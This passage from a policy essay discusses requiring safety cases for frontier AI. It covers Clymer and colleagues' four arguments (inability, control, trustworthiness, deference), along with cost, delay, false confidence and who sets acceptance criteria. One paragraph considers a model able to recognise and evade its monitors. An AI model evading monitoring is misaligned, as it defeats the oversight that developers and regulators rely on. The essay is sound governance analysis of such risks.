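Buhl and colleagues proposed in 2024 that safety cases could support both companies' own decisions and government regulation. They also set out what still had to happen before safety cases could play much of a role in either. A legal duty modelled on British practice would add a review before release and a visible structure linking claims to evidence, both of which the EU Code lacks.

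Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- The system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, even without safeguards.
- It is capable of one, but controls such as filters and monitoring would prevent it.
- It could get around the controls, but it is trustworthy and wouldn't try.
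- A credible AI adviser judges the system to be safe.

The developer needs the next argument only when the previous one fails. If a model solves 2% of the hacking exercises, the first argument is enough. If it solves 30%, the developer needs the second and has to show that the filter works. If the model can recognise and evade its monitors, the developer needs the third argument, that the model is trustworthy, but nobody has a reliable test for that.

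This leads to the objection that the science is immature. Developers can make a decent safety case for weak models, which need one least, but not for the strongest. Requiring proof of safety would then amount to banning the most capable models, and American legislators have so far retreated from much milder limits, such as the bar in the RAISE Act. Supporters can reply that if a developer can't explain why its model is safe, regulators should know this before the release. A law could also require a developer to submit a safety case without requiring the case to succeed. The developer would mark the gaps in its argument, and someone accountable would decide whether to accept them.

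Critics also point to the cost. If a thorough safety case costs $5 million to write and review (an invented figure), a developer that produces ten in three years spends $50 million. That is 0.5% of the $10 billion minimum spending in the FRONTIER Act's top tier and 5% of the $1 billion minimum in the tier below, so the expense is modest for the largest companies but considerable for smaller ones. Delay may be a bigger problem, since a few weeks of review matter a good deal when a competitor is about to launch. Legislators could limit both the expense and the delay by requiring safety cases only above a capability threshold, as Google DeepMind does in its own framework, and by letting developers reuse the parts of a case that haven't changed.

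The danger of false confidence is harder to address. A polished argument could reassure a minister more than a plain list of test results, even if its main assumption is wrong. A law that required a safety case but didn't require anyone to challenge it could repeat the mistakes made with the Nimrod. One remedy, suggested by the FRONTIER Act's verifier, is for the developer to write the case and pay a licensed outsider to challenge it. Legislators could also keep some prescriptive rules alongside the safety case, such as a monthly check that every filter is switched on.

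A safety case also needs an acceptance criterion, and proposals to require safety cases must specify who sets it. If developers do, a company can argue carefully that it meets a limit no one else would accept. The groups that wrote to the Senate want the government to set the standards, but for many frontier risks there are no agreed figures to put in a law. A regulator could begin by publishing the criteria companies choose, along with their reasons, and reject the weakest criteria.
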